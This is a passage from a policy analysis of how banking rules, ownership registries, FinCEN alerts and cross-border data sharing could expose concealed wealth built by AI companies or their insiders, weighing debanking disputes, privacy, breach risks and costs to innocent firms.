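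A president can quickly change what banks look for. The White House's *Restoring Integrity to America's Financial System* (2026), an executive order of 19 May, gave the Treasury 60 days to publish warning signs about employers of unauthorised workers, including the use of shell companies and nominee accounts. FinCEN published them in June. The order also required a proposed rule within 90 days, but the proposal took about 180. A government could use the same procedure to make banks look for hidden AI wealth, or to make them distrust a rival's customers.

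Forethought argues that safeguards are still worth having, because one person can't remove them all and a leader may try to seize power only when the opportunity is obvious. Financial records are harder to destroy when many institutions hold copies. An administration can delete a federal registry, as FinCEN plans to do with most of its own, but it would struggle to erase the files of ten banks, a state's company records and a foreign tax authority's data. Scattered files are also harder for an honest investigator to combine, so spreading them out to protect against a captured government slows detection under an ordinary one.

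### Disputes over closed accounts

The best evidence of political pressure on these checks comes from arguments over "debanking", the refusal or closure of accounts because of a customer's views or line of business. In August 2025 President Trump ordered bank regulators to look for policies that encouraged it. The OCC reviewed the period from 2020 to September 2025 and found that all nine of the largest national banks had debanking policies (Newsroom America, *OCC Report Finds All Nine Largest National Banks Had Debanking Policies*, 2026). Comptroller Jonathan Gould, who runs the OCC, called the evidence "irrefutable".

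*Top regulator says big banks rejected customers over politics* (Brown, 2026) describes banks rejecting customers on both the left and the right. PNC denied a media company a credit line after employees objected to its conservative owners. Capital One turned away abortion-rights groups and a gun-rights organisation. JPMorgan repeatedly refused a conservative retailer, and employees later removed references to the retailer's politics from the bank's records.

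The OCC could not say how common such decisions were, and some of its examples are weak. In one, TD Bank staff had raised concerns about an anti-immigration group that applied for a pandemic loan, but the group withdrew its application because it didn't qualify. JPMorgan says its policies forbid political discrimination, and it agrees with the administration that years of regulatory scrutiny made banks too cautious, which would make regulators partly responsible.

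The President who ordered the review has a conflict of interest because he is suing JPMorgan, one of the nine banks, for allegedly closing his accounts for political reasons, which the bank denies. According to Compliance Week's *Banking experts see Trump’s fingerprints on OCC’s ‘debanking’ report* (2026), experts saw political motives behind the report. Ni's *DOJ subpoenas banks in widening Trump campaign against debanking* (2026) reports that federal prosecutors have also demanded account-closure data from banks. All this gives banks a reason to worry about whom they refuse, though it doesn't make the documented refusals untrue.

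The order of May 2026 pushed banks in the opposite direction. It asked them to look harder at customers who might be in the country unlawfully, on the grounds that such accounts carry risks of fraud, trafficking and unpaid loans. In June, *As banks close accounts, experts point to immigration crackdown* (Berry, 2026) reported that banks had abruptly closed the accounts of more than 20,000 consumers in recent months. Experts blamed immigration policy, though some closures may have had other causes. WilmerHale warns that a future administration, Congress or the states may investigate how banks used the immigration questions. More generally, Mondaq notes that a bank can follow today's requirements and face trouble later from the same regulators.

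An AI group with political friends could exploit this. Anti-money-laundering duties can justify refusing a customer, but the OCC warns that banks may use them as a "pretext". A well-connected founder who didn't want to explain $300 million in income could complain that the questions were political, and a nervous bank might accept a less complete answer. Banks may give way without officials asking them to. The OCC found that Bank of America tried to revive its relationship with a private-prison company after Trump returned to office, although the reputational risks had barely changed.

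### Possible changes

The table separates changes people have already proposed from extensions by analogy, which would apply an existing kind of rule to AI wealth but have no known sponsor.

| Change | Status | Supporters | Opponents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restore the ownership registry | Existing proposal, now in court | Twenty states, Washington, D.C., and transparency groups | The Treasury and small-business groups |
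| Check the wealth of senior AI insiders | Extension by analogy | None known | Probably the insiders and their banks |
| Publish a FinCEN alert on concealed AI income | Extension by analogy | None known | Probably privacy groups and small AI firms |
| Cover investment advisers | Existing rule, postponed to 2028 | Transparency groups | Much of the fund industry |
| Cover formation agents | Existing proposal; the House passed a version in 2022 | Members of both parties | The American Bar Association, because it would also cover some lawyers |
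| Share data across borders faster | Existing proposals for crime; an extension for lawful wealth | FATF and EU governments | Privacy advocates |

**A restored registry** is the only change on the list that would let an investigator find all 40 of the partners' companies from one name. The main objection is the cost to millions of harmless businesses, which a narrower version would reduce. If only companies with at least $50 million in assets had to report, and one company in a thousand qualified, about 32,600 companies would file. At about $2,600 for a first report, near the top of FinCEN's range, they would pay roughly $85 million in total, compared with $21.7 billion under the original rule. A group could split its money among smaller companies, but hiding $10 billion that way would take more than 200 of them, each with its own paperwork and probably its own bank account.

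**Checks on AI insiders.** Under FATF standards, banks establish how senior foreign officials became rich, and do the same for domestic officials when the risk is high. The checks, which also cover relatives and close associates, exist because officials can divert public money. A senior employee of an AI developer can similarly divert computing power or use an unreleased model to trade. A bank that knew an executive's salary and shareholdings could compare them with a sudden $50 million.

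The cost in staff time would be modest. For illustration, if the rule covered 5,000 people and each check took 20 hours at $100 an hour, banks would spend $10 million a year. Privacy is a bigger problem, because an engineer and her husband have not agreed to the scrutiny that officials accept as part of public office. Banks may also avoid such customers. In 2023, after complaints from its own members, the British Parliament required banks to treat domestic officials as less risky than foreign ones. The rule would also miss the five partners if they had never worked for a leading developer.

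**FinCEN could issue an alert** within weeks, without a new law. The alert could describe an AI company whose income is far out of proportion to its staff and whose representatives won't say who owns it, or an insider whose trading profits far exceed any known savings. FinCEN usually asks banks to put a keyword in reports that respond to an alert, so one analyst could find them all with a search. This is the cheapest of the promising options, and banks found customers linked to Russian oligarchs after similar guidance. But the alert would have to concentrate on possible crimes, such as diverted computing power or tax evasion, because FinCEN has no authority to declare lawful wealth suspicious.

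Advisers and formation agents may know more about the group than its bank does, so extending money-laundering rules to them would require two more groups of people to ask questions. Ronald Pol found that rules for professionals made no measurable difference to confiscation, which is a reason to expect only modest gains. Rules for advisers could also miss a company that trades only its own money, since it may not need an adviser. Lawyers argue that a duty to report would damage clients' trust in them, but this objection is weaker for agents who only file forms.

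**Faster data sharing.** If three foreign governments in turn each take four months to answer, a fortune that doubles every three months grows sixteenfold while the investigator waits. If each took two weeks, it would grow by about 40%. No other change on the list would save as much time in a cross-border case. But a foreign government could use the same channel to find a dissident's savings. Limiting fast answers to requests about a suspected crime would reduce that risk, but it would also exclude requests about a lawful fortune.

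### Data breaches and innocent customers

Keeping more records also means that more can be stolen or leaked. In 2024 a US court sentenced Charles Littlejohn, an IRS contractor, to five years in prison for leaking the tax records of President Trump and thousands of other wealthy Americans to journalists. The victims did not consent, and most of the records revealed no crime, though someone who wanted hidden fortunes exposed might still welcome such a leak. A leak from a registry of home addresses and passport numbers would expose far more people, including some who are hiding from a violent former partner. The narrower registry would limit the damage by leaving most small companies out.

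Stricter monitoring would also affect many innocent firms for each guilty one. Suppose a FinCEN alert led banks to flag one in a thousand of the roughly 5.46 million company accounts opened each year, and that five of those accounts belonged to hidden AI groups. Even if the banks caught all five, they would also flag about 5,455 others. If they closed 2% of the flagged accounts to be safe, about 109 innocent companies would lose their bank. Some would be young AI firms with few staff and fast-growing income, which could fail after a month without a payroll account.

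Such mistakes are hard to fix because a bank is not allowed to tell a customer that it has filed a SAR. Regulators could require banks to give a general reason for closing an account, allow time to move the money, and have a second employee review the decision. These protections would also give a hidden group notice and extra weeks to move its money.
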